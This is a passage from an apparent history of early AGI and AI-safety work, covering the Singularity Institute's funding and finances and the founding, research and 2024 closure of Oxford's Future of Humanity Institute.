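
- Nobody can build an AGI.
- General intelligence does not exist.
- Special-purpose systems work better than general-purpose ones.
- Current AI already includes AGI.
- The time for AGI research has not come yet.
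- AGI is mere hype.
- Research on AGI produces no useful results.
- An AGI would be dangerous.

Their definition of "general" as a potential to learn partly answers the second objection. In reply to the first, Wang argues that some doubters misunderstand what AGI researchers are attempting or what computers can do. He also notes that many researchers treat intelligence as a matter of degree, and for them the useful question is how to measure it. In reply to the third and fourth, he points out that special-purpose solutions lack flexibility, that AI's existing techniques are fragmented and hard to combine, and that a technique must take a very different form inside a general-purpose system. CALO's engineers had run into the same difficulty in getting its many learning components to work together.

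The objections that AGI was premature and unfruitful were harder to answer. Goertzel argued in 2007 that researchers finally had the tools to design AGI systems in detail and seriously attempt to build them. Six years later he conceded to Muehlhauser that AGI had not yet had a dramatic success, only "diverse, modest successes". The complaint that AGI was ill-defined also had some force, since a funder could fairly ask which of several aims the money was meant to support. Wang distinguishes five things that projects try to reproduce: the structure of the brain, human behaviour, practical problem-solving ability, a set of mental functions, and general principles of rationality. He adds that the best way to achieve one of these aims is usually not a good way to achieve the others.

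Only the last of the eight objections concerned AI safety. According to Wang, most AGI researchers think, on current evidence, that their work will benefit humanity. They have discussed safety at their meetings since the beginning, but he believes the open problems are a reason to speed up AGI research rather than slow it down. This would not have reassured someone who avoided AGI because it seemed dangerous, though none of the sceptics above gave that reason.

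### A field of its own

Trying to build a community had seemed hopeless to Goertzel until around 2002, when he began to think that attitudes might be about to change. He told Muehlhauser that a main goal of building one was to make it easier to attract money or volunteers to his own projects, though he also wanted to encourage other approaches.

Goertzel first had to find people who were doing relevant research and were willing to contribute to a book on such a theme, which he was editing with Cassio Pennachin. His working title was "Real AI", but he decided it was too provocative, since narrow AI is real too. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel thought it lacked pizzazz but used it because nobody had suggested anything better. He later discovered that Mark Gubrud had already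 used the phrase in passing in an article about future technologies, though the research field got its name from Legg's suggestion. Most of the chapters dated from 2002 and 2003, and the book came out in 2006.

The first workshop grew out of an unsuccessful attempt to raise money. In 2005 Goertzel began working with Bruce Klein, a futurist whose main interest was human immortality. Goertzel had persuaded him that AGI systems could solve the biological problems of ageing, and asked him to find investors. Klein tried for a while, then concluded that they should first raise the profile of AGI in general. They held the workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, and made it free to attract the right people. The two organisers paid for it, mostly with Klein's money, from what Goertzel called their "quite limited personal funds".

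The first full AGI conference took place at the University of Memphis in 2008, and others followed every year. Goertzel wrote individually to sympathetic researchers, including some he knew only through their work, to ask for papers. He insisted that the conferences stay neutral between approaches, so that a logician, a neuroscientist and a designer of cognitive architectures could all present. He also found that people who would never have submitted a paper might still accept an invitation to give a keynote, which let them take part without calling themselves AGI researchers.

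This made AGI more respectable. Goertzel and several co-authors, including people from IBM and some well-known researchers of the older school, published a paper on AGI in AI Magazine, the field's mainstream periodical. The main American AI society let the organisers advertise in its magazine and send postcards to its members. Related conferences started, including one on biologically inspired cognitive architectures, the subject of DARPA's abandoned programme. Goertzel thought his efforts had had a serious effect, but admitted that nobody could know how the field would have developed without them. Others, including some in mainstream AI, were calling for a return to general-purpose systems at about the same time, so a change already under way may have helped him.

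The new outlets did much less for anyone who needed a salary. The Journal of Artificial General Intelligence, which Wang looked after from 2009, published little because he preferred a few good papers to many. In 2013 it was still missing from the Science Citation Index, a database that many universities use to decide which publications count, so an academic could publish there and get no credit from an employer. The conferences were better attended, but when Goertzel described their achievements, he listed collaborations, friendships and legitimacy, but no new posts or grants. By then he was a research professor at Xiamen University in China, but he was also chief scientist of a financial prediction company and chairman of a bioinformatics company.

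The term "AGI" had more success than the researchers who had adopted it. Large companies started using it after deep learning began to produce impressive results in the 2010s. Wang complains that many people now equate AGI with large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, and have never heard of the other approaches to AGI.

Muehlhauser interviewed Goertzel because MIRI wanted to create an academic field for Friendly AI research and hoped to learn from his experience. Goertzel doubted that the name "Friendly AI" would catch on and recommended finding famous researchers who would vouch for the subject. He also asked whether people already worked on the problem under another name, or wanted to but feared the stigma. There had been such people in AGI ten years earlier, and they only needed to be brought together. He thought building a field would be harder if Friendly AI had none.

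## How was the Singularity Institute paid for?

From 2000 to 2012 the Singularity Institute relied mainly on gifts from individuals, and a handful of supporters gave most of the money. In its first five years it struggled to support one researcher. It could afford a small staff after Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal, began giving in the winter of 2005–06, but at the end of 2011 it still had only enough savings for about five months. Some of its spending went on AGI research and on a conference about future technology in general, so its budget was larger than the amount donors were paying for AI safety.

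### One salary, 2000–2005

Two of the founders, the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins, provided the money to start the institute. Issa Rice's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the institute's incorporation in Georgia to 27 July 2000 and the start of tax-deductible donations to 8 April 2001. Until 2006 the institute described its main purpose on its tax filings as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It started work on Flare, a programming language meant for this task, in 2001 and abandoned it in 2003.

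The institute's first newsletter, *The SIAI Voice* (Emerson, 2004), shows how little money it had. Tyler Emerson, the new executive director, was seeking large donors to match up to $10,000 in smaller gifts, and had a first pledge of $2,000. The money, $20,000 at most, would all go towards a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky. The newsletter also thanked the donors of March and April by name. Edwin Evans had given $7,000, Mikko Rauhala $1,200 and two others $200 each. Five people gave every month, three of them $10. If all five paid in both months, the institute took in $9,160, about three-quarters of it from Evans. The monthly gifts, the only income it could count on, came to $3,360 a year.

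Emerson still described the aim as producing the world's first AGI. The institute had two confirmed members of a development team and was looking for more. But its policy was not to start a project that might threaten humanity until it had proved that the result would be good for everyone, so donors were paying for theory in the meantime.

Most of what is known about the institute's accounts in this period comes from *SIAI – An Examination*, an essay by Brandon Reinhart (2011) based on its Form 990s for 2002 to 2009. A Form 990 is an American charity's yearly public tax filing, which shows its income, spending and officers' pay. Reinhart had never given to the institute before and finished the essay wanting to give more than planned, so the commentary is friendly, but anyone can check the figures against the forms. Until 2005 the institute paid Yudkowsky through research grants instead of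 a salary. According to the forms, no public funds went into these grants, because he was also an officer. What this meant is unclear, since the 2004 newsletter asked the public to pay for him.

### Thiel and the move to California

In February 2005 the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area. Thiel later backed a matching challenge, in which he would add a dollar for every dollar that others gave, up to $100,000. The challenge could therefore bring in $200,000, ten times as much as the one in 2004. According to Rice's timeline, it ran from 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006 and succeeded. Thiel joined the institute's board of advisers six days before it ended.

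Donations rose markedly from 2006 on, which Reinhart attributes to new large donors. The institute put its officers on salaries that year, and its spending on their pay jumped. Most of the donations in 2007 came from three people, who gave $323,000 in total: Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. In 2008 the institute spent more than it took in, apparently because it was using up money left over from 2007.

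In 2007, as its income grew, the institute changed its stated purpose to the development of "safe, stable, and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence". That September, Ben Goertzel became its director of research. He was an AGI researcher whose applications to DARPA and NIST had failed two years earlier. In 2008 the institute and Goertzel's company Novamente supported the launch of OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, and Google's Summer of Code paid for 11 interns to work on it. Goertzel concentrated on OpenCog at the institute until 2010. Donors who feared AGI might not have expected a charity founded to make it safe to help pay for AGI research.

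From 2010 the filings described a broader purpose: to develop the theory of safe self-improving AI, help create a research community around safe AGI, and otherwise improve humanity's chances of surviving future technology. This was easier for the institute to afford. In February 2011 its staff estimated that a project to build a Friendly AI could cost several million dollars a year, and the institute had never raised even one million.

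### Income and spending

ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page in the news organisation's database of charity filings, gives extracted figures only from 2010 on. The earlier rows of the table are incomplete. They come from Reinhart's reading of the forms, except for the 2009 income, which comes from the notes of Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, who interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011.

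| Year | Income | Spending | Result | Balance at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2003 | – | – | surplus | – |
| 2004 | – | – | surplus | $32,450 |
| 2005 | – | – | surplus | $95,105 |
| 2006 | – | – | surplus | – |
| 2007 | over $323,000 | – | surplus | – |
| 2008 | – | – | deficit | – |
| 2009 | $631,794 | – | surplus before theft | $169,602 |
| 2010 | $914,898 | $644,669 | +$270,229 | $439,831 |
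| 2011 | $946,356 | $955,744 | –$9,388 | $430,443 |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,314,099 | +$319,847 | $752,290 |

The table's balance for 2005 is the opening balance from the 2006 form. The 2005 form gave a year-end balance about $70,000 higher, probably because it left out some programme costs. The balance for 2009 is the 2010 balance minus the 2010 surplus.

The institute grew quickly, but from almost nothing. Its income from 2010 through 2012 totaled about $3.5 million, a little over a third of what DARPA had reportedly set aside for the first phase of BICA. Growth was also uneven. In 2011, donations fell 12 percent, from $756,002 to $664,211, while spending rose 48 percent.

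The filings also show that the institute had few paid staff besides its officers. In 2010 it paid its officers $201,200 and reported no other wages. Other wages rose to $27,083 in 2011 and $188,729 in 2012. The institute was therefore more than ten years old before it had a sizeable payroll for staff who weren't officers.

### The theft

In November 2009 the institute discovered that a former contractor had embezzled money, and it reported a loss of $118,803. This was almost a fifth of the year's income and far more than the institute paid any of its staff. Without the theft it would have started 2010 with about $288,000 instead of $170,000.

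According to Rice's timeline, Amy Willey Labenz found the discrepancies within about two months of starting as an intern in September. Since a new intern could find them that quickly, probably nobody had been checking the accounts carefully. The institute made her its chief compliance officer in December and its chief operating officer the following April. It also pressed criminal charges and eventually recovered some of the money.

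Readers of Reinhart's essay disagreed about what the theft showed about the institute. One called it "totally embarrassing" that an organisation meant to protect humanity had not protected itself from such a common risk, and suspected it of keeping quiet to avoid more embarrassment. Michael Vassar, the institute's president, had told supporters by email that the legal case limited what he could say. Another reader thought one failure of internal controls made further failures more likely. That is reasonable, although the institute did tighten its controls. One reply to Reinhart reported that board members could now check the bank accounts online at any time and reviewed the transactions every month. The board had also changed, and now consisted of three large recent donors, Vassar and Yudkowsky. Donors have a good reason to watch the money, but this arrangement also let them outvote the people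 they were funding.

Other safeguards took longer. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) still included plans to publish a conflict-of-interest policy, a policy for setting officers' pay and independently prepared accounts. The earliest accountant's review listed in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Transparency and Financials* is for 2012.

### The Singularity Summit

The institute's only sizeable source of earned income was the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference it founded in 2006 with Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Speakers covered many future technologies as well as AI safety. The 2007 Summit cost $101,577. Admission was free until 2008, when the institute began to charge fees and accept sponsors.

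After that, the Summit roughly paid for itself, and Reinhart reports that it made a surplus in 2010. The institute's programme income, nearly all of it from the Summit, was $158,891 that year, $282,134 in 2011 and $295,086 in 2012. But most of this income went back into running the Summit. In February 2011 the staff told GiveWell that it was only slightly profitable.

Ticket buyers could easily have got a different impression. A notice for the 2010 Summit on the Lifeboat Foundation's website described a ticket as a tax-deductible donation, "almost all of which goes to support our ongoing research and academic work". This may have been true of one additional ticket, since an extra attendee costs the organisers little, but it could have been true of ticket income as a whole only if sponsors paid nearly all the Summit's costs.

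The Summit was probably worth more to the institute as a way of meeting people. By 2011 it attracted about 1,000 attendees, some of whom might become donors or researchers. Reinhart made this argument but admitted that such benefits are hard to measure.

In December 2012 the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation. Its filing for that year includes $332,324 from the sale of assets. ProPublica does not identify the assets, but they were most likely the Summit. Without this money, the 2012 surplus of $319,847 would have been a deficit of about $12,000. The institute ended the year with more savings than ever before, mainly because of a one-off sale.

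### The budget of February 2011

Karnofsky's notes contain the fullest account of what the institute's money bought. The staff gave rough figures from memory, and both sides agreed to publish them as estimates. Four full-time employees had salaries. A fellows programme, which brought people to live and work with the staff for a few months, cost about $15,000 a month. Over a full year, the budget looked roughly like this:

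| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, research fellow | $80,000 |
| Michael Vassar, president | $60,000 |
| Amy Willey Labenz, chief operating officer | $50,000 |
| Anna Salamon, research fellow | $36,000 |
| Fellows programme | $180,000 |
| Everything else | $94,000 |
| Total | $500,000 |

The salaries added up to $226,000, or 45 percent of spending. The fellows programme cost another $180,000, which left $94,000 for travel, legal and accounting fees, equipment and everything else. Most of the money for fellows went on room and board, since only three people received a stipend, of $1,500 a month each. The staff said the programme had almost paid for itself through donations.

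The staff's estimated total looks too low beside the 2010 tax filing, which lists spending of $644,669, but the estimate probably leaves out the Summit. If the Summit cost about as much as it earned, the rest of the institute spent about $486,000, which is close to the estimate.

The staff put the past year's income at between $500,000 and $700,000, of which Thiel had given $250,000, or between 36 and 50 percent. His share may have been somewhat lower, because the filing for 2010 lists $756,002 in donations, and $250,000 is 33 percent of that.

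Small donors could not have filled the gap. In spring 2011 a volunteer organiser urged readers of Reinhart's essay to help the institute's Facebook fundraising page reach $10,000. The page had raised $9,606, less than 4 percent of what Thiel had given in a year.

### Depending on one donor

If Thiel had stopped giving, the staff's figures imply that income would have fallen to between $250,000 and $450,000. Spending was $500,000, so the institute would have had to raise or save between $50,000 and $250,000 a year. It had $439,831 in the bank at the end of 2010, which would have covered a $250,000 gap for less than two years if nothing else went wrong.

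This made hiring risky, because a salary commits the institute for years and donors can decide each year whether to give again. A cautious director would hire only as many people as the institute could pay without its largest donor. The four existing salaries already took up between half and 90 percent of the income without that donor, before rent or travel. Fellows who stayed for a few months and worked mostly for room and board were much easier to afford, because the institute could end the programme at short notice.

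Even when the Singularity Institute had enough money for the year, it did not always arrive in time. In its August 2011 plan, the institute wanted to arrange lines of credit because of "recurring cash-flow pinches" when it had to pay staff or rent event space. If its fundraising grew by $500,000 and stayed at that level, it planned to hire two more full-time researchers, run a two-week summer programme for young mathematical talent, offer prizes for solving important problems, and invite professors on sabbatical. Without the increase, it planned to add unpaid or loosely attached people, such as research associates and volunteers.

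Six months earlier, the staff had told GiveWell that they had no immediate plans for more funding, though they liked to keep a small surplus in case they met someone they wanted to hire. The institute sometimes struggled to make payroll, but it could not hire a researcher on an extra $50,000 that might never come again. It lacked income that it could count on, and probably also people it was ready to hire.

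The institute tried to find other large donors. From 21 December 2010 to 20 January 2011, Jaan Tallinn, a developer of the internet telephone service Skype, and Edwin Evans, who had given $7,000 in 2004, matched up to $125,000 in gifts. If others gave the full amount, the challenge raised $250,000, as much as Thiel had given in a year. According to the institute's staff, Tallinn had spent several days in the Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal of its ideas, and started giving after he found none.

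This made the institute less dependent on Thiel, but it still relied on rich individuals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has had thousands of donors since 2000, but only a dozen entries appear on its current list of those who have given at least $500,000. The list includes the Thiel Foundation, Tallinn and Evans. It does not include Zahra and Cartmell, who together gave more than half of the $323,000 in 2007.

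### Was the money well spent?

Critics of the institute's spending mostly objected to Yudkowsky's pay and the cost of living in the Bay Area. The argument took place in the comments on *SIAI Fundraising* (Reinhart, 2011), an early draft of the essay about the tax forms. The form for 2009 listed Yudkowsky's pay as $95,550. He replied that the payroll company had counted his January 2010 salary in the wrong year, and that he received only his normal salary.

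One critic thought even this was too much. The critic argued that Yudkowsky should live more cheaply and leave the money for more staff, since he asked other people to give up part of their income because any additional dollar might decide humanity's future. The critic also argued that the institute could move somewhere less expensive, since it mostly produced philosophical essays, few of its employees were computer scientists, and Thiel could support it just as well from a distance.

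Yudkowsky answered that his salary roughly matched his spending, that it paid for housing and healthy food for two people, and that he was not saving for retirement. He refused to discuss it further, saying "My salary is my own, to do with as I wish". Another commenter estimated that $95,550 in total compensation would leave about $50,000 after tax, and that rents near the institute were double those in the commenter's own city. Reinhart pointed out that Yudkowsky could earn a fair amount more as a software developer.

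Supporters of the Bay Area location argued that donors like to meet the people they fund. One recalled being annoyed when the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, moved from Florida to San Francisco, but then seeing it receive millions of dollars in donations and grants within a year or two. The same commenter suspected that the institute would never have won Thiel's support if it had stayed in Atlanta. Thiel's challenge started ten months after the move, which is consistent with that suspicion but does not prove that the move caused it.

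The budget supports the defence of the institute's location. Thiel's $250,000 was more than all four salaries combined, so losing him would have cost the institute more than it could have saved even if the staff had moved somewhere cheap and worked for nothing. A small chance of losing him would have outweighed a modest saving on rent. Reinhart nevertheless suggested moving to "a cheaper part of the planet", because researchers who had to accept low pay would find it easier to live there.

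The criticism of Yudkowsky's pay is harder to dismiss. Half of his $80,000 would have paid for another researcher at Salamon's salary of $36,000. But he was the institute's best-known researcher, and his essays attracted many of its supporters. If lower pay had driven him to a software company, the institute would have lost much more than the $40,000 it saved.

Both sides were arguing about inputs, but a donor also needed to know what the institute achieved with them. GiveWell's doubts were mainly about these results. Reinhart thought the institute used its money very efficiently, but still asked it to itemise its programme costs and report more often on its researchers' work. Donors could at least look at attendance and ticket sales for the Summit. The essay left open how they would verify the value of the core research.

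## Which universities would house work on AI risk, and on what terms?

Oxford was the first university to house an institute that studied advanced AI as a threat to humanity. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) opened there in 2005, with money for three years, because a rich donor wanted academics to think about the future. AI became one of its main research subjects only in about 2011, and until then its staff spent much of their time on questions that ordinary academic funders would pay for. In the United States, a panel of leading AI researchers discussed the dangers of advanced AI in 2008–09 and mostly judged them remote.

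### James Martin's gift

Nick Bostrom had a conventional academic job before founding the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). He held a British Academy fellowship in Oxford's philosophy faculty from 2003 to 2005, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*. Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, writes that the philosopher Julian Savulescu told Bostrom that James Martin was planning to fund research about the future, and that Bostrom then made his case to the university's development office. According to FHI lore, he won Martin over at a dinner for donors. Bostrom no longer remembers which dinner happened when, and Martin died in 2013.

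The Independent reported that Martin had made his fortune by lecturing, writing and consulting on information technology. He thought university researchers had become too specialised. Physics Today's *Oxford tackles the future* (2005) put his gift at £60 million, while Ough puts it at more than £70 million, perhaps because of later additions. On either figure, it was the largest gift in Oxford's history.

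The money set up the James Martin 21st Century School, now the Oxford Martin School, a group of research institutes on subjects such as ageing and the environment. CORDIS's *New Oxford research centre to tackle the world's greatest problems*, a notice from the EU's research news service, gives the School's income from Martin as £3 million a year, or 5 percent of £60 million. The School funded nearly all its institutes for three years, based on project outlines with clearly defined objectives. FHI's first-year budget was £203,665, about 7 percent of the School's yearly income.

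Martin therefore contributed little money to starting FHI, but nobody else was likely to provide it. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the institute's final report, argues that academic funders prefer research with high prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline, and that FHI began with none of these. Anders Sandberg worked there from 2006 until it closed and is hardly neutral, but FHI's first outside grant, which came from the European Union for work on the ethics of human enhancement, supports his account.

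### What the terms cost

That EU grant paid for FHI's first major project, ENHANCE, which ran from 2006 to 2008 and examined the ethics and social effects of improving human abilities. The Oxford team, which FHI shared with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, took the part on cognitive enhancement. Sandberg writes that the staff tried to produce the required "deliverables" while protecting time for the questions they cared about most. Enhancement was still part of FHI's own agenda. In his speech at the opening, Bostrom had named it as one of FHI's three lines of work, along with global catastrophic risks and better methods for studying large questions. Of the three, enhancement was the one that already had a place in academic ethics.

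The institute had only three salaried researchers besides the director in its early years, according to Sandberg. Timelines Wiki lists four who joined in 2006, two of them in December, so the number probably varied. None of these posts was for work on making AI safe. Rebecca Roache worked on the ethics of enhancement and new technology, Nicholas Shackel on theoretical ethics, and Rafaela Hillerbrand on decisions under risk and uncertainty. Sandberg had a doctorate in computational neuroscience and was interested in whole brain emulation, the idea of copying a human mind into a computer.

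Bostrom could not hire whomever he liked, because members of the wider faculty sat on the appointment panels and candidates needed work that the panels and the academic community could understand. Senior people from disciplines other than philosophy were nearly impossible to appoint, according to Sandberg, which was a handicap for an institute interested in AI. Those who were hired accepted temporary contracts in exchange for not having to teach.

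Some of FHI's potential donors noticed that its research was scattered. Bostrom responded on LessWrong, a forum that grew out of a blog FHI helped start. He said FHI lacked unrestricted funds and guarantees of future funding, so "we have to chase academic funding pots" and then do some less relevant work. He feared that private donors would treat that work as a reason not to give, which would force FHI to chase still more academic money.

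Bostrom was asking for donations, so he had a reason to blame the shortage of them. FHI did have some private money by then. According to its report for the year to September 2009, about half its budget came from the Martin School and half from philanthropists. The report lists gifts of £230,987, of which one anonymous philanthropist gave £161,308, or 70 percent. FHI depended on this one donor for about a third of its budget, much as the Singularity Institute depended on Peter Thiel.

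If gifts made up half of FHI's budget, it had about £462,000 in 2008–09, or some $710,000 at the time, only about an eighth more than the Singularity Institute's income for 2009. Supporters often assumed that Oxford's name had made FHI much richer than the Singularity Institute. When Kaj_Sotala (2011) compared the two on LessWrong in *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, one reader remarked that FHI had "raised a lot more money". The same reader suggested that the two might complement each other, since FHI had Oxford's prestige but had to follow a more conservative path.

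### The case for academic discipline

Even under these constraints, FHI's handful of people produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and 5 books between November 2005 and July 2007, and had 32 more papers in preparation. Some of the papers must have been under way before FHI opened, because journals are slow, and Sandberg admits that a fair amount of the research may have served to fulfil grants. Still, several publications became standard references on the risks FHI cared about.

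Some of the work that suited a philosophy faculty also proved useful for studying existential risk. Hillerbrand, whom FHI had hired to study decisions under uncertainty, wrote a paper with Sandberg and Toby Ord on very unlikely disasters. If a safety report puts the chance of an experiment destroying the Earth at one in a billion, but has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious error of theory, modelling or calculation, then the risk depends mostly on how likely disaster is if the report is wrong, and the one in a billion figure is not very informative. The three researchers applied this argument to particle accelerators and found that earlier safety analyses were somewhat flawed. It applies equally to confident dismissals of the risk from AI.

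Ideas that had circulated mainly among amateurs also reached academic audiences through conferences and publications. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had no university post, spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks and later wrote a handbook chapter with Bostrom on the ethics of AI. In 2012 and 2013 Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong published journal papers on two claims that people worried about AI had long discussed. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system can combine high intelligence with almost any goal, so a highly intelligent machine need not be kind. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as gaining resources and ensuring their own survival. A paper in *Minds and Machines* was harder for academic critics to ignore than the Singularity Institute's self-published work.

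Opinions of FHI's research differ. Seth Baum, who works on catastrophic risk at another organisation, told Ough that FHI had backed up its fame with significant research, unlike some famous commentators on the future of civilisation. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at FHI, thought much of its research was low quality and perhaps even harmful, because it treated risks separately and neglected the institutions that produce them. Peer review could not settle that disagreement, since a sound paper can still address the wrong question.

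FHI probably benefited more from having to write for academics than from having to write about the subjects its project funding specified. Writing for academics forced the staff to state their arguments in a form that outsiders could check, and it gave later researchers something respectable to cite. By 2010 FHI had concluded that enhancement, one of those subjects, was likely to matter much less in the coming years than AI or global catastrophes, and it began to wind that work down.

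### The turn to AI

In 2009 Bostrom started a book about existential risk, and its chapter on AI kept growing. Sandberg writes that the problem of superintelligent systems, especially ones that improve themselves, proved much deeper than expected. The chapter became a research project and eventually *Superintelligence* (2014). In January 2011 FHI held its first conference devoted to AI and circulated an early manuscript. The speakers included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, then a new company. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong as a technical AI safety researcher in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. In December 2012 it ran a second conference alongside that year's AGI conference in Oxford.

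The first technical safety posts thus came six or seven years after the institute opened, at about the same time as better funding. In 2011 the Martin School agreed to support a programme on the long-range effects of future technology, a topic broad enough to include AI. The School provided about £400,000 a year for three years, roughly twice its previous funding. The posts probably required both the growing book and the new money, since FHI could hardly have hired safety researchers on a grant for enhancement ethics. Most of the figures below come from Sandberg.

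| Source | Period | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin School | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million | Founding grant and extensions |
| Martin School | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million | Future technology |
| One private donor | 2012–2014 | £225,000 | Supplement to the technology programme |
| Amlin, a reinsurer | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million | Shared errors in insurers' risk models |
| Other private donors | before 2016 | £760,000 | Various |
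| European Research Council | awarded after 2014 | €2 million | Decisions under radical uncertainty |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million | General support |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | up to £13.3 million | General support and recruitment |

The first five rows total about £4.4 million, well over half of it from the Martin School. They leave out ENHANCE and other research grants, so FHI's true income was higher. Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* gives 2012 as the end of the School's support, and its *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) gives 2015, probably because only the later date counts the technology programme.

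Amlin's money, like ENHANCE's, was tied to a particular research topic. Insurers relied on the same few catastrophe models, and Amlin wanted to know whether a flaw in one could make many companies fail at once. Sandberg calls the work useful but not a natural fit for FHI, which later handed it to another Oxford institute. FHI did not have large sums to spend as it wished until after *Superintelligence* made it famous.

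### Machine ethics and the AAAI panel

A few other academics worked on machine ethics, the more practical study of how to build systems that take moral considerations into account when they act. Wallach and Allen (2009) wrote about "artificial moral agents" in the blog post *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, and Oxford University Press published their book on the subject that year. Machine ethics could start with systems that already existed or soon would, such as a program that advises doctors, so it did not require anyone to believe in superintelligence. It is unclear how much money the field had or who provided it.

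The most prominent discussion of long-term risk took place inside the AI profession. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Barbara Grosz, but nobody from FHI or the Singularity Institute. The participants worked in three groups, on long-term outcomes, shorter-term problems, and ethics and law. After several months of discussion by email and telephone, they met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. The organisers chose Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA.

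The chairs stressed that the biologists had met during a moratorium on fast-moving research, whereas AI scientists openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing. The interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), described overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about a large-scale loss of control. The group on long-term outcomes suggested telling the public how unlikely these outcomes were and focusing on shorter-term challenges.

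Yet the same group thought more research would be valuable on how to understand and verify the range of behaviour of complex systems. Some members also wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion and technical work on how likely one was. These proposals were close to a research programme for AI safety, and a grant committee would have trusted the people making them. But the interim report announced no money for the work, and a funder who read the whole document would have learned that the experts saw no hurry. In a later set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and had struck the panel as too alarmist. He added that many AI researchers had changed their minds within five years, mainly because machine perception had started to work.

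*One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces the study of that name, a series of reports based at Stanford University, back to the panel. By then Cambridge also had an institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which started in 2012. Its first executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had been FHI's administrator.

### Why FHI closed

FHI had about 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic, and more money than it could use. The 2018 grant was the largest in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty and about three times the total of the first five rows of the table. Much of it went unspent, which Sandberg blames on the faculty's limited administrative capacity for hiring and on the freeze on hiring and fundraising that it imposed in 2020. Negotiations occasionally eased the freeze, but FHI could rarely replace researchers who left. By June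 2022 it had shrunk to its 2017 size. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

Former staff mostly say that university paperwork gradually brought about FHI's end. An administrator counted 308 emails needed to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. Jan Kulveit, who led a project that forecast the spread of COVID-19, was offered philanthropic money to extend it worldwide, but found that the university could not easily accept a grant for hiring outside software engineers. Several people told Ough that relations had worsened after a new faculty chair arrived in 2018. The chair declined to comment.

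They also found fault with FHI. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had founded its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter that praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who put his own research before relations with the university. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough's magazine version of the story, gives a small example of the friction, in which FHI forgot to cancel a SIM card it had bought for a guest and the faculty had to pay the monthly charges. Sandberg concedes that FHI did not invest enough in university politics and several times misjudged how colleagues would take its messages.

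FHI and the faculty also valued different things. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, said the faculty's "currency" was well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI's was ideas that could improve the world. In its early years FHI had needed such papers to survive. Once philanthropists were paying for nearly everything, it had less reason to produce them, and the faculty had less reason to put up with an institute that had outgrown it and employed more non-philosophers than philosophers. The Global Priorities Institute, which was in the same faculty and had related interests but a more conventional academic style, outlived FHI.

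In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a 1996 email in which he wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people. Oxford suspended him while it investigated. In August it told him it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. According to Bostrom, the university later said the email had nothing to do with the closure. The freeze had begun more than two years before the email became public, so the email cannot have been the original cause, though it may have lost FHI allies when it needed them.

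Oxford has said little in public about closing FHI. In a statement, it said that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and decided to close the institute after doing so. It also acknowledged FHI's important contribution to an emerging field. Bostrom reports that the university privately gave a more specific reason, that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI, and Oxford has not contradicted him. This reason is credible given Sandberg's remark about the faculty's limited capacity for hiring, but it does not explain why the two sides could not find another arrangement. Senior staff discussed moving to the physics faculty, joining a college or leaving Oxford, but they were reluctant to give up the university's name. Nearly all the detail comes from FHI's side, and a faculty administrator might describe the 308 emails differently.

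Within four months of FHI's closure, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the philosophy faculty, with entirely new staff. So by 2024 the faculty was willing to house work on big questions about AI, though it would no longer house FHI.

### Advice to a successor

Sandberg's report ends with advice for anyone who wants to found a similar institute. On money, its main point is that long-term funding with few restrictions on topic is worth more than a large sum. FHI's history supports this, although its large, flexible 2018 grant was of little use without the cooperation of the university, which still controlled whom FHI could hire. A founder should therefore negotiate with the host as carefully as with the donor. The report recommends cultivating good relations with the host, finding people who can translate between the two cultures, and adding structure as the organisation grows.

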